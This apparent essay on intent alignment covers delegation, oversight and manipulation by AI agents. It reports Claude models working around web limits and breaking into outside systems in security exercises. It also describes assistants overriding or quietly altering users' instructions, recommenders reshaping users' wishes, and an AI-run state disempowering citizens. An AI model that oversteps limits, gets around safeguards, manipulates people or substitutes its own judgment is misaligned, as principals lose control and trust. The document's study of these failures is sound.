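Huang and colleagues also estimated how much answering the agents' questions would have helped. For each run in which an agent had asked something, they replaced the result with the average for the full instructions. This recovered some of the unfinished work but left most of the violations. Only those runs could improve, so the agents must have committed most of the remaining violations without asking anything.

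Agents that search the web and write long reports behave similarly. For *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of real queries from three junior researchers. In 203 cases, a researcher rewrote a query after seeing an answer, and 176 of these rewrites added information, most often about the question's scope. The team then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three standard tests and gave both versions to three agents.

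Answers to the vaguer questions were less useful to the user but cited their sources just as accurately, so checking the references would not have revealed the problem. Most often, the agents showed no sign of noticing that the question was incomplete. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Wen and colleagues also found that, for vaguer questions, fewer of the words in the agents' searches came from the user's question and more came from no visible source, which suggests that the models were filling the gaps with what they had learned in training.

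*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that models told to ask more often either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help. How much models ask also varies by vendor. *LHAW* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Google's Gemini models asked for too little in 31%.

Training models to ask about unclear requests works better. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of the unclear instructions in one test, and it chose correctly between asking and answering 84% of the time when clear instructions were included. The model in *Asking What Matters* (2026) matched GPT-5's results on unclear programming tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions to GPT-5's 5.1, because it focused on relevant questions the user could answer.

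These methods mostly teach a system to recover information that the user already has. An agent trained this way might correctly conclude that the president had told it everything she knew, and never bring up the roads.

### Misreading a limit and disregarding one

An agent that breaks a rule nobody told it about has misjudged what its principal wanted. Knowingly getting round a rule is a different fault, and repeating the rule may not fix it. Two Claude models seem to have done this when they silently changed AlShikh's work orders, since the orders were clear.

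Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, sorts further cases into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that Claude sent the police a tip it had invented.

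Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact. It withheld many details to protect the organisations involved, so it is hard for outsiders to tell the two faults apart. Claude may have submitted the form because it misunderstood what its task allowed. The link shorteners are harder to explain as a misunderstanding, because an agent would have little use for one until it had hit the limit.

Researchers can sometimes separate the two by correcting the agent's beliefs and seeing whether it stops. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had made this false, so they could have been making an honest mistake, like Christiano's assistant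 with the apples. But when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that this was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely, so its mistaken belief cannot explain everything it did.

Anthropic adds that the models never tried to hide their actions, that they sometimes tried to stop, and that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Its earlier statement, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), identified a willingness in the models to do harm to complete a narrow task, as well as motivated reasoning. Motivated reasoning makes the two kinds of failure harder to tell apart, because an agent determined to finish its task may convince itself of an interpretation under which the limit doesn't apply. A principal who read only that interpretation could mistake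 the failure for an innocent error.

Fuller instructions and better questions reduce misreadings. To stop an agent from disregarding instructions, a principal needs barriers that hold whatever the agent concludes. Anthropic responded with such a barrier when it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

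### What people want to approve

The check in Herd's proposal relies on people wanting to approve plans and on their reading them properly. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, provide evidence on the first point. They had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files and send messages, for five everyday tasks with made-up documents. The students rated each task on scales from 1 to 5, and these were the averages:

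| Task | How well it went | Trust in the agent | Wanted it to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

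OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students objected, although most thought the email was adequate or good. One had told the agent to send it and still expected it to pause first. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret". The person accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without authorisation.

Checking the assignment had the highest stakes but provoked no such reaction, because the agent only gave its opinion and left the student to submit the work. Pochampally and colleagues suspect that people object most to actions that are irreversible and visible to others. The email task differed from the others in several ways, so their study cannot isolate the cause.

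The students seem to have cared about making the decision as well as about the result, and the formal models of assistance mostly leave out the first concern. The students also had a practical reason to want a preview, since it would have let them change the wording. In a survey of 64 students before the experiment, only 6% preferred to delegate fully and 5% preferred to do everything themselves.

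A 45-minute session with five tasks is a poor test of whether people would keep reading requests carefully for months. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, cite earlier research in which people who faced too many prompts granted more access than they should have. They compared 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The commercial agents often made users choose between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer that gave them little information or control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action its permission settings covered, and the researchers found no way to grant approval in advance. In its agent mode, they could not set any permissions for the browser the agent controlled.

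Five of the proposals avoid most prompts by predicting from context what the user would allow. The system then infers her permission much as it infers her wishes. If it misjudges her wishes about the roads, it may also misjudge whether she would want to be asked about them.

Neither study measured how often people approve an agent's requests without reading them. Routine approval is a plausible danger, and research on older software supports this, but it is uncertain how large the danger is for current agents.

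### One decision in a hundred

Suppose the president's AI makes 10,000 decisions a day and she can review 100 of them, or 1%. In an eight-hour day, she would have just under five minutes for each. If she had to approve all 10,000, she would have less than three seconds for each, so her approval would mean almost nothing.

How much she learns from seeing 1% of the decisions depends on who picks the 100. If she draws them at random, she has one chance in 100 of seeing any particular decision, such as the choice of the roads plan. She is much more likely to see a mistake that the AI makes often. If it makes the same mistake 300 times a day, the chance that her sample includes at least one instance is about 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. If it makes the mistake once a day, she will need 100 days on average to see it.

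Usually, however, the system chooses which decisions she reviews. Suppose that 100 of each day's decisions would matter to her, and that the system shows her 80 of them and 20 routine ones. A random sample of the same size would contain only one important decision on average, so she is far better off with the system's selection. But if the system leaves out the other 20 for the same reason every day, she may never see decisions like them. A system that asked only when it was unsure, like the off-switch robot, would also leave out cases where it was confident but wrong.

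She could reserve ten of her 100 places for a random sample. If the system's selection was as accurate as before, its 90 cases would include 72 important ones, eight fewer than she used to see. About once every 50 days, the random ten would include a decision of the kind the system always misses. Losing the eight cases is worthwhile if one such discovery exposes a false assumption behind all the misses, but not if the misses are unrelated.

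Developers also have more transcripts than people can read. After the first three break-ins came to light, Anthropic found that its original scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a set containing the fourth incident, because it had relied on an AI agent's search. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, still far too many for people to read, so Claude reviewed them. It found the four known incidents and no others as severe.

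### Which decisions to hand over

The president therefore has to let her AI make most decisions without review. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when it would be rational for a principal to let an agent make all of them. In their model, she has beliefs about the world and a utility function *u*, which measures how good each result is for her. The agent has beliefs and a utility function of its own, and she is uncertain about both. She should be willing to delegate everything if, for every set of options and every option *a* in that set,

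𝔼[*u*(the agent's choice)] ≥ 𝔼[*u*(*a*)]

where both averages use her own beliefs. In other words, there must be no decision in which she would expect to do better by choosing for herself.

Kevin Dorst and colleagues published a theorem in 2021 showing that a person who shares an agent's values still needs "total trust" in it to let it make every decision for her. This means that whenever she learns that the agent expects something to be worth at least a certain amount, she must come to expect the same. A president who has reason to doubt an AI's forecasts therefore should not let it make every decision, even if it is perfectly aligned.

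If their values can differ, Herrmann and colleagues prove that she also needs near-perfect alignment. Imagine that she finds out exactly what the agent believes and values. Whenever she would then prefer one option to another, the agent must prefer it too. One exception is enough to break the condition. If she would rather protect the roads and the agent would rather protect the operations, then she should make at least the decision between those two herself, and so she should not delegate every decision. (The theorem assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the range of possible decisions is wide enough to include such cases.)

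Someone who delegates only certain kinds of decision can accept much more disagreement. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, the principal will face only bets on whether it rains, which she considers as likely as not. Her agent can tell whether it will rain but is far too cautious in its forecasts, putting the chance at 60% when rain is certain and at 40% when there will be none. Suppose a ticket costs 50p and pays £1 if it rains. If she chooses for herself, she breaks even on average. The agent buys only when it is going to rain, which earns her an average of 25p. She would not do better without the agent at any ticket price. But if she knew what its forecasts meant, she would still disagree with some of its choices, such as refusing a 90p ticket when rain is certain.

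Good information can also make up for different values, within limits. In another example, Alice may open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. She always opens it, and gets 2 on average. Bob can rule out one value the box doesn't contain before deciding whether to open it. If he shared Alice's values and chose for her, her average would rise to 2.33. But Herrmann and colleagues distort how he values the payoffs, adding 4 to all of them half the time and subtracting 3 from all of them the other half. Alice's average then falls to 1.92, so she should choose for herself. If the distortion were less than 1 in either direction, Bob's choices wouldn't change and Alice would still average 2.33.

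Delegation can also change which decisions arise, because an agent may be able to do things its principal can't. The president could not rearrange every hospital's surgery schedule overnight, but her AI could. These extra options can justify using an agent whose values differ somewhat from hers, though they can also be a reason not to use it if they expose her to much worse results.

These results favour delegating by type of decision. The president could let the AI handle the operating lists, where its knowledge matters most, and keep the decisions about who bears the burden. Similarly, the students with OpenClaw let it search their files freely but wanted to approve its emails.

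### Checks that change the outcome

A president could approve 100 decisions a day without influencing any of them if the system chose the cases and offered her one recommendation for each. To influence them, she needs to see alternatives. If the system shows her only the roads plan, refusing it seems to leave her with long waits. Even if it shows her both plans, the system still chose which plans to list, and its vendor's training might affect what it left out. She could guard against that by asking officials or a second company's model to propose their own plans.

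The president also needs to know the system's assumptions before it acts on them. In three of the four conditions Wen and colleagues tested, agents that stated an assumption and carried on lost more quality than agents that noticed nothing. Stating the assumption may not have caused the loss, because the agents may have noticed only the worst gaps. But an assumption stated in a finished report comes too late to improve the report. If the AI tells the president before it moves any money that it is assuming road repairs can wait, she can correct it in a sentence.

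Reversible steps would give her more time. The students mostly objected to sending the email, and a health service can often separate preparing an action from carrying it out in the same way. Before telling any patients, the AI could list the operations it would postpone. It could also try the roads plan in one region for a month. Huang and colleagues similarly recommend that agents ask for clarification before any action that depends on an unresolved requirement. A trial would also help a president who has no view about the roads, since she could form one after seeing what the cuts did there.

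The most useful change would be for the president to set her own rules about which decisions must come to her. The rule "Ask me before you take money from another department or cancel an operation" would have caught both plans, and she could have written it without an opinion about roads. Ordinary software could enforce most of this rule by blocking the payment or cancellation until she approved it, even if the agent disregarded its instructions. Twelve of the proposals Michael and Roesner reviewed enforce permissions predictably, either with ordinary software or by asking the user, but none fully combines this with precise policies and little work for the user.

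Her rules would still have gaps, because she can't foresee every kind of decision, just as Hart's lawmakers didn't foresee the toy car. A limit on single transfers would miss a hundred small ones, so she would need to limit the running total too. Pochampally and colleagues warn that people who face complicated permission settings may choose very loose or very strict ones to avoid the effort. If her rules sent her 500 decisions a day and she could read only 100, the system would probably again choose which ones she read, unless she narrowed the rules or found more people to read the cases.

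## When the system changes what its principal wants

Suppose the president's rules work, and her AI brings her both the roads plan and the operations plan before it moves any money. She has no view about who should bear the cost, so she will form one from the AI's briefing. Consulting her therefore gives the AI a chance to influence her answer. If the briefing leads her to prefer the roads plan, carrying it out will match her intent exactly, but the AI will have helped create that intent.

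### Two ways to match an intention

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2024) argue in *Position* that aligning an AI with human intent is not enough to make it safe, even if the AI is also truthful. People judge such an AI by whether its actions match their intentions. The AI can improve the match by changing either its actions or their intentions, and a test that only compares the two at the end can't show which changed.

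For instance, the AI might predict that the president, left to herself, would come to favour the operations plan. It could carry out that plan. If the roads plan were easier, it could instead convince her that roads matter very little and carry out the roads plan, and she would still get what she wants.

Mitelut and colleagues go further and expect intent-aligned systems to converge on strategies that reduce human agency, meaning people's power to choose and control their present and future goals. They base this on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. If designers make satisfying intentions the target and give AI ever more complex problems, removing human control becomes the best solution, because someone with a few settled wishes is easier to satisfy than someone who keeps revising them.

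The first claim is hard to dispute, but the second depends on what designers reward. Christiano defines alignment by what a system is trying to do, so a system that altered the president's wishes to make its own job easier could fail his definition even if it then matched those wishes perfectly. But engineers can't reward motives directly. They mostly reward behaviour that people approve of, which is much closer to the kind of target that worries Mitelut and colleagues.

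### Preserving agency

Mitelut and colleagues propose that a safe system should evaluate each output's immediate usefulness and, separately, its later effects on human agency. Their formal definition of an agency-preserving interaction relies on the second evaluation.

A simplified example shows the case for keeping an action's usefulness now separate from its agency score, which measures how much power it leaves the person to choose and control her goals later. Suppose that running the hospitals without any officials scores 12 for usefulness and 2 for agency, while keeping enough officials to take over scores 7 and 6. A system that added the scores would get rid of the officials, since 14 is more than 13. A system that first ruled out any action with an agency score below 5 would keep them.

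To meet such a requirement, the president's AI would have to look years ahead and consider whether anyone could still run a hospital without it, and whether its briefings were narrowing the range of plans she considered. It might also have to refuse some of her orders. Suppose she sincerely told it to run the hospitals and never trouble her with them again. A system aligned only with her intent would obey, but an agency-preserving system would have a reason to refuse, because refusing would protect control she might want next year, even though it would take away some control she has today.

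Somebody would also have to measure *A*(*a*). Mitelut and colleagues say it is unknown how much real control people have over their futures, even without AI. *Intent aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, an earlier version of the argument, warns that people "in the loop" to judge harm will increasingly be unable to detect it unless designers make protecting agency a priority. It therefore gives AI systems a growing share of the work of evaluating agency. The president would then rely on a system's estimate of her agency as well as its model of her intent.

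### Before, after or without the system

If an AI can change what a person wants, its designers have to decide which of her wishes count. They could use the wishes she had before she used the system, those she has afterwards, or those she would have formed without it. Micah Carroll and colleagues compare these and several other standards in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They model a person whose reward function, the score she gives each action, can change over time and in response to what the AI does.

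In one of their examples, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. As he is now, he scores a day without them at 10 and a day with them at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he would score a day without them at −100 and a day with them at 100. Over three days, the totals are:

| Whose wishes count | Never show them | Show them every day |
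|---|---|---|
| Bob before contact | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he would be without the system | 30 | −300 |
| Bob afterwards | 30 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at the start of each day | 30 | 100 |

The recommender should leave Bob alone if we judge by what he wanted before contact with it, or by what he would have wanted without it, but it should convert him if we judge by what he wants afterwards.

Many recommender systems work roughly like the last row, because they count each click when the user makes it. Converting Bob scores −100 on the first day and 100 on every later day, so over *n* days it beats leaving him alone if −100 + 100(*n* − 1) > 10*n*, which is true from the third day onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible sets of wishes and can't return to the first after changing. If the person's average score could be higher after the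 change than before it, a system that adds up scores in this way will bring about the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. Making systems plan only for the short term isn't a reliable remedy, since a short-sighted system has an incentive to use clickbait that will later lose it the user's trust.

Training language models on human ratings is usually closer to the third row, because raters judge an answer after reading it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may encourage a model to win raters over by any means available, including flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information.

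Carroll and colleagues give the same numbers to another case, which makes it less obvious that Bob's earlier wishes should count. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once it has, she is full of energy and glad of the nudges, and she would want them even on days when she was too tired to welcome them. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone. Since the numbers are the same in both cases, the justification for treating them differently has to come from something the model omits, such as how the change came about.

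Serving a person's earlier wishes can also lead a system to change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became. Using the wishes he would have formed without the system doesn't help, because without it he would still want to be a poet.

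### A budget with three answers

In Bob's case, his wishes before contact and his wishes without the system are the same. The two can differ when a person would have changed her mind even without the system. Suppose the president, unlike in the original example, starts out preferring to cut roads. Without an AI, a winter of complaints about potholes would make her prefer to drop operations by the end of the year. The AI has a third plan, to borrow the money, and a year of its briefings on cheap debt would persuade her to prefer it. The table scores each plan out of 10 under each set of wishes.

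| | Before contact | Without the system | After the briefings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads plan, no briefings | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Operations plan, no briefings | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Borrowing plan, with briefings | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A system that serves her original wishes picks the roads plan, which scores 8. A system that serves the wishes she would have formed without it picks the operations plan, which scores 7. A system that serves her later wishes has to judge each plan by the wishes it would leave her with. If the system doesn't brief her, she ends up with the wishes in the second column, so the roads plan scores 2 and the operations plan scores 7. The borrowing plan comes with the briefings, so it scores 10 and the system picks it.

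All three systems understand the president perfectly, but they use the budget differently. The third also has to compare a 7 from one version of her with a 10 from another. The comparison makes sense only if both versions use the same scale, and Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons are possible.

They propose a more cautious standard, under which a system may act only if no version of the person would rather it had done nothing. The operations plan is the only one of the three that passes, because it scores at least 4 in every column. But this standard can easily prevent a system from acting. If the operations plan had scored 2 in one column, the AI would have had to do nothing. Doing nothing is also the only choice that passes in Bob's and Diana's cases.

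Each standard has a practical weakness for the president. If the system serves her original wishes, nothing she learns can change what it pursues. Serving the wishes she would have formed without the system requires guessing how that year would have gone, and would ignore any true and important fact that only the AI could have told her. Serving her later wishes rewards the system for changing them. The system could instead serve her idealised wishes, as Yudkowsky proposes, but somebody would have to decide what counts as ideal.

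In the original example, her wishes before she uses the system favour neither plan, because she has no view about the roads or the operations. She might never have formed one without the system. Her wishes after the briefing may be the only ones that favour one plan over the other.

### Four ways to brief a president

These standards compare what a person wants at different times but don't account for how she came to want it. Most people would care whether the president changed her mind because of a good argument or a trick. Suppose the hospitals perform a million planned operations a year and the operations plan would drop 30,000 of them. Her AI could present this in several ways.

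| | What the AI does | If she knew why it had done so |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Reports how many operations and how many miles of road repairs each plan would cost | She would have no reason to discount it |
| Persuading | Recommends the roads plan and gives reasons that she can examine | She would already know, because it argues openly |
| Framing | Writes "97% of operations will go ahead" or "30,000 patients will lose their operations" | She might ask for the other version too |
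| Manipulating | Sends the plan at midnight, having learned that she approves almost anything when she is tired | She would probably put off the decision and feel angry |

The last column gives a rough test. If the influence works only when the president doesn't know why the AI chose it, it is probably manipulation. A rule against lying wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because every statement involved may be true.

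Framing is the hardest to classify. The AI has to state the number of dropped operations somehow, and either version is accurate. If it picked the percentage because she usually thinks in percentages, it would be helping her understand. If it picked the same wording because presidents who see percentages approve more cuts, it would be manipulating her. Engineers could distinguish the two by checking whether the AI's choice of wording changes with how clear the wording is or with how often it gets a yes. This check doesn't require the AI to have intentions in the human sense, since training that rewards approval could lead it to favor wording that gets a yes without anybody planning it.

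### The wish not to be manipulated

A defender of intent alignment can reply that the president doesn't want her AI to manipulate her. A system trying to do what she wants would take that into account along with her wishes about hospitals, so it wouldn't send the plan at midnight. A system that did send it would be misaligned, so its conduct wouldn't count against intent alignment.

This is a good reply to the claim that intent-aligned systems will reduce people's agency by design, but it depends on when the system consults her wish. A president whom the AI had thoroughly manipulated might approve of everything it had done, so the system has to go by her earlier wish not to be manipulated, even if it goes by her later wishes on other subjects. It must also give this earlier wish enough weight. The chatbot that inverts its users' orders counts as aligned in Carey and Everitt's model because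 alignment there depends only on whether the chatbot shuts down at the right times.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their own model, which can represent what a person thinks of each action but cannot directly represent what she thinks of a change in her wishes. They suggest letting reward functions score such changes too. Bob could then give a low score to becoming a conspiracy theorist, and Diana could give a high one to becoming energetic.

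Even with this addition, the AI would still have to decide how to influence her. Suppose it knows 40 relevant facts about the two plans and she has time to read ten. It could choose those ten in about 848 million ways. Every briefing would be true, but some would make her more likely than others to choose the roads plan. The AI can't avoid this by keeping quiet, because she would then decide based on whatever she last heard from somebody else. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about social media, where any choice of content will influence the user.

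Her wish not to be manipulated rules out any of these briefings that the AI chose to get a particular answer from her, and any that hide a fact she would obviously want to know, such as the closure of an ambulance route. Millions could still remain. The AI has discretion over which of them to send, and in this case its discretion affects what she wants as well as how it carries out her order.

How serious this is depends on what guides the choice. An AI that picked the ten facts most relevant to the patients and drivers affected would influence her much as a good civil servant does. She could reduce its discretion by setting the form of the briefing in advance. For example, she could require it to give every plan the same space, begin with the harms to whoever loses out, and state both the number and the percentage. She would then have chosen part of the influence on her before she knew which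 plan it would favour. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI systems can help people in acceptable ways without a complete theory of whose wishes should count when wishes change, because people already help one another without one.

### Which advisers people choose

Experiments have begun to show what people want from an AI that might change their minds. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas in which two values favoured different decisions. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. The first recommended the decision favoured by the person's stronger value and appealed to that value. The second recommended the same decision but appealed to the other value. The third appealed to the stronger value but recommended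 the opposite decision.

In one dilemma, a parent must choose between a promotion and more time with the children. If the parent cares most about family, the third adviser recommends the promotion because the extra money is a way to look after the children.

When participants chose which adviser they would ask, they picked the third 40% of the time, 8 to 10 percentage points more often than either of the others. The preference weakened when they considered using the advisers for new tasks. They also rejected all three more often as the AI's role grew, from 12% of choices when the AI would only be consulted to 38% when it would act for them.

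People therefore seem quite willing to hear a case against the decision their values suggest, as long as it starts from what they care about. That is encouraging for open persuasion, but a manipulative system could use the same approach. The president's AI could present the roads plan as the caring choice if she valued compassion, or as the prudent one if she valued thrift. Park and colleagues measured which adviser people preferred, and the results above don't show whether any adviser changed their decisions. The researchers also inferred each participant's favoured decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have wanted the promotion all along, in which case the third adviser was agreeing with them.

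### Holding people to their earlier wishes

Personal assistants that remember past conversations can make the opposite mistake and give too much weight to what someone used to want. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) calls this "relational schema lock-in". The assistant builds a picture of a user over many exchanges, then follows that picture over her latest instruction without her permission.

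Yang first collected 118 public reports about AI assistants, companions and role-playing systems. In one, a user asked for a final image prompt. The assistant refused, listed the pictures the user had already tried that day and called the requests procrastination. In another, a programmer who wanted to learn had told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for some, the assistant enforced the programmer's own rule and declined, which delighted the programmer. Yang searched specifically for accounts of assistants resisting their users, so the reports can't show how common such behaviour is.

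Yang then tested six models. Each spent ten rounds talking with a simulated executive about his past decision to remove a senior employee called Alex. Depending on the version, the executive stood by the decision, wavered or came to regret it. He then asked the model for a message that went against the conversation. For example, an executive who had defended the removal asked for an offer to reinstate Alex. Each model had 45 of these conversations.

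| Model | Wrote the message | Messages with unrequested changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 45 | 3 of 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 of 45 | 9 of 26 |
| GLM-5 | 34 of 45 | 13 of 34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 of 45 | 29 of 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 of 45 | 8 of 44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45 of 45 | 9 of 45 |

When Yang gave five of these models the same requests without the earlier conversation, they wrote all 130 messages. The earlier conversation therefore led to the refusals, at least for the models that often refused. Claude usually withheld the message until the executive explained himself or reconsidered. DeepSeek almost always wrote it but often added an apology or self-blame that he hadn't asked for.

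When the executive asked for their opinion, the models gave one based on the earlier conversation in 268 of 270 cases. Even GPT-5.5, which had written every message, did so every time. The models differed in whether they acted on their opinions without being asked.

A second scenario produced more drastic changes. A founder talked through plans to sell shares to the public, decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only nine of 90 responses carried out the decision, while 45 withheld the email and 36 told the board that the company was pausing or delaying the sale. Most of the models tested now have successors, so the rates may be out of date. Similarly, if the president had defended the road cuts to her AI for months and then ordered it to cancel them, it might draft a letter that only suspended them.

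In July 2026, Yang ran an experiment with 360 participants to see what people do with such a letter. They managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a start-up and used an AI assistant, whose replies Yang had scripted, to write a letter in support of it. Later in the story, the lead investor pulled out most of his money. All the participants decided to withdraw completely and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling their investment. For 60 of them, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment.

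Of those 60 people, 45 sent the suspension letter. Eleven of the 45 sent it even though they said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. The other 34 no longer gave cancellation as their final intention. The letter may have changed their minds, or they may have adjusted their answers to fit what they had just done. An evaluator who compared only final intentions with the letters sent would have judged the assistant aligned with most of the 45.

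Open disagreement instead made participants less likely to send a letter. When the assistant simply obeyed, 88.8% sent one, compared with 55.4% when it objected, challenged the decision or asked permission to give advice. When it substituted the suspension letter, 87.5% sent a letter, but only 11.2% cancelled as they had decided to. These figures include 125 people whom Yang otherwise excluded because of a technical problem during recruitment. The participants had no real money at stake, and a president might read a letter about her hospitals more carefully, though she would also have far more letters to read.

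## A ruler who governs through an intent-aligned AI

Suppose the president now puts her AI in charge of the whole state, including taxes, courts, police and the army, rather than just a health service. It serves her faithfully and protects her position so well that no parliament, court or election can remove her. She is then a dictator who does almost none of the governing. Whether a human or an AI rules the country is partly a matter of words, but the answer affects who has lost power, whom people should blame for what the state does, and how they could have prevented the dictatorship.

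### What the ruler and the ruled have lost

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) distinguishes three ways AI systems could disempower people. Domination is illegitimate power over someone, where power means the ability to make her do things she otherwise wouldn't. An honourable basketball coach has power over a team but doesn't dominate it, because the players consent and the coach uses the power for their good. Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a good life, for instance by finding food and shelter or forming friendships. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over how civilisation develops.

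Bales writes about AI systems that seize power for their own goals and don't care whether people flourish. The president's AI has no such goals, but his categories still help distinguish her position from her citizens'.

| | The president | Her citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Escapes it if she can stop the AI without its cooperation | Suffer it, since they have no check on the power over them |
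| Incapacitation | Escapes it, and can do far more than before | Depends on what she wants for them |
| Disenfranchisement | Depends on whether she still steers the state | Have lost their say, whoever steers it |

A president who wanted her people to be healthy and prosperous might leave them better able to build good lives than any earlier government had, while one who wanted monuments might leave them hungry. In both cases, the people would live under a power that could be used against them, which is enough for domination on Pettit's account.

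Who rules matters most for disenfranchisement. Bales says disenfranchisement would rule out any process in which humans play a central role, and he counts the whims of a single dictator as such a process. By his definition, the people of this country have collectively kept their influence if the president is in control, and lost it if the AI is. This distinction could matter later to citizens who used to vote, even though they may find it empty now. If the president controls the state, persuading or overthrowing her could change everything, and if she doesn't, it might change very little. Citizens may even hope the AI is less faithful to her than it looks, since, as Bales remarks, a cruel dictator losing control is different from a democracy losing it.

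### The amateur and the experts

Long before AI, rulers depended on people who knew more than they did. The German sociologist Max Weber, in *Bureaucracy*, described the political master as a dilettante facing experts, whether the master was a parliament, an elected president or an absolute monarch. Officials understood the business of government and increased their advantage by keeping their knowledge secret. When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees abolishing serfdom, his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

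Weber thought that an absolute monarch was in some ways weaker against his officials than a constitutional king. The king could learn about their failings from public criticism, whereas the absolute monarch knew only what they told him. By the same reasoning, when the president freed herself from parliament and the voters, she lost the people most likely to tell her what her AI was getting wrong.

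Rulers defended themselves by sitting in council with several experts and using each to keep the others in check. They could also replace difficult officials, because ambitious ones were always waiting for promotion. These methods sometimes failed. A fuller translation of *Bureaucracy* describes how the Russian tsar's ministries fought one another with intrigue and long memoranda while he looked on as a helpless amateur.

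The president's AI is more loyal than these officials. It would have abolished serfdom when Frederick told it to, and it has no career to protect by keeping secrets. Weber's officials drew their power from superior knowledge and used it partly for their own interests, whereas the AI has the knowledge but no interests of its own. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about why governments will want such systems. If states manage to control AI officials, those officials won't build power bases, take bribes or defy orders out of conviction.

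The AI is also much more capable than any official, and it has no rival. A patient king could learn much of a minister's job, but the president could not learn the AI's in a lifetime. If the AI misunderstands her, every department will misunderstand her in the same way, and no rival minister will report the mistake. She could buy a second AI from another company to criticise the first. That would restore something like the king's council, although she might be as lost as the tsar when the two disagreed.

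The fact that the state would collapse without the AI is not enough to show that the AI rules. Weber pointed out that slaves were just as indispensable wherever they did most of the work, yet they held no power. The comparison is limited, however, because the AI also commands the army and writes every report the ruler reads, which most slaves did not do.

### Four views of who rules

The president arguably rules because the state pursues her goals. If a rival who wanted a war replaced her, the whole state would start preparing for one, whereas if an equally faithful and capable AI replaced the current one, the state would still pursue what she wants, with some details changed. Weber observed that human bureaucracies likewise work for anyone who gains control of them, so an occupying enemy has to change only the top officials.

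This swapping test gives a different result when the president has no view on an issue. If neither she nor her rival has ever thought about roads, swapping them would not change the roads budget, but swapping the AI for a different one might change it a great deal.

One argument that the AI rules starts from the number of such questions. The health service alone made 10,000 decisions a day, of which the president could read 100. If the whole state makes 20 times as many and she reads no faster, she sees one in 2,000. The AI settles the rest, including whom the police investigate and how courts apply the law, and most of its decisions concern matters she has never thought about. It therefore has nearly all the real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense. But this count gives every decision equal weight. Invading a neighbour matters more than a million orders for bandages, and the president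 may well make that decision herself.

Control might instead be divided, with the president deciding on war and the broad shape of the budget while the AI decides almost everything else. Bales's definition allows for this, since he treats disenfranchisement as a matter of degree. In one of his scenarios, people keep a flourishing civilisation on Earth while AI systems build another across the rest of the galaxy. He describes humanity there as largely disenfranchised, but admits that some would deny it had lost power at all. The disagreement is about how much each domain should count, and the same problem arises in the president's state. It also matters who divides the decisions, because an AI that chooses which questions are important enough for the president controls how much she decides.

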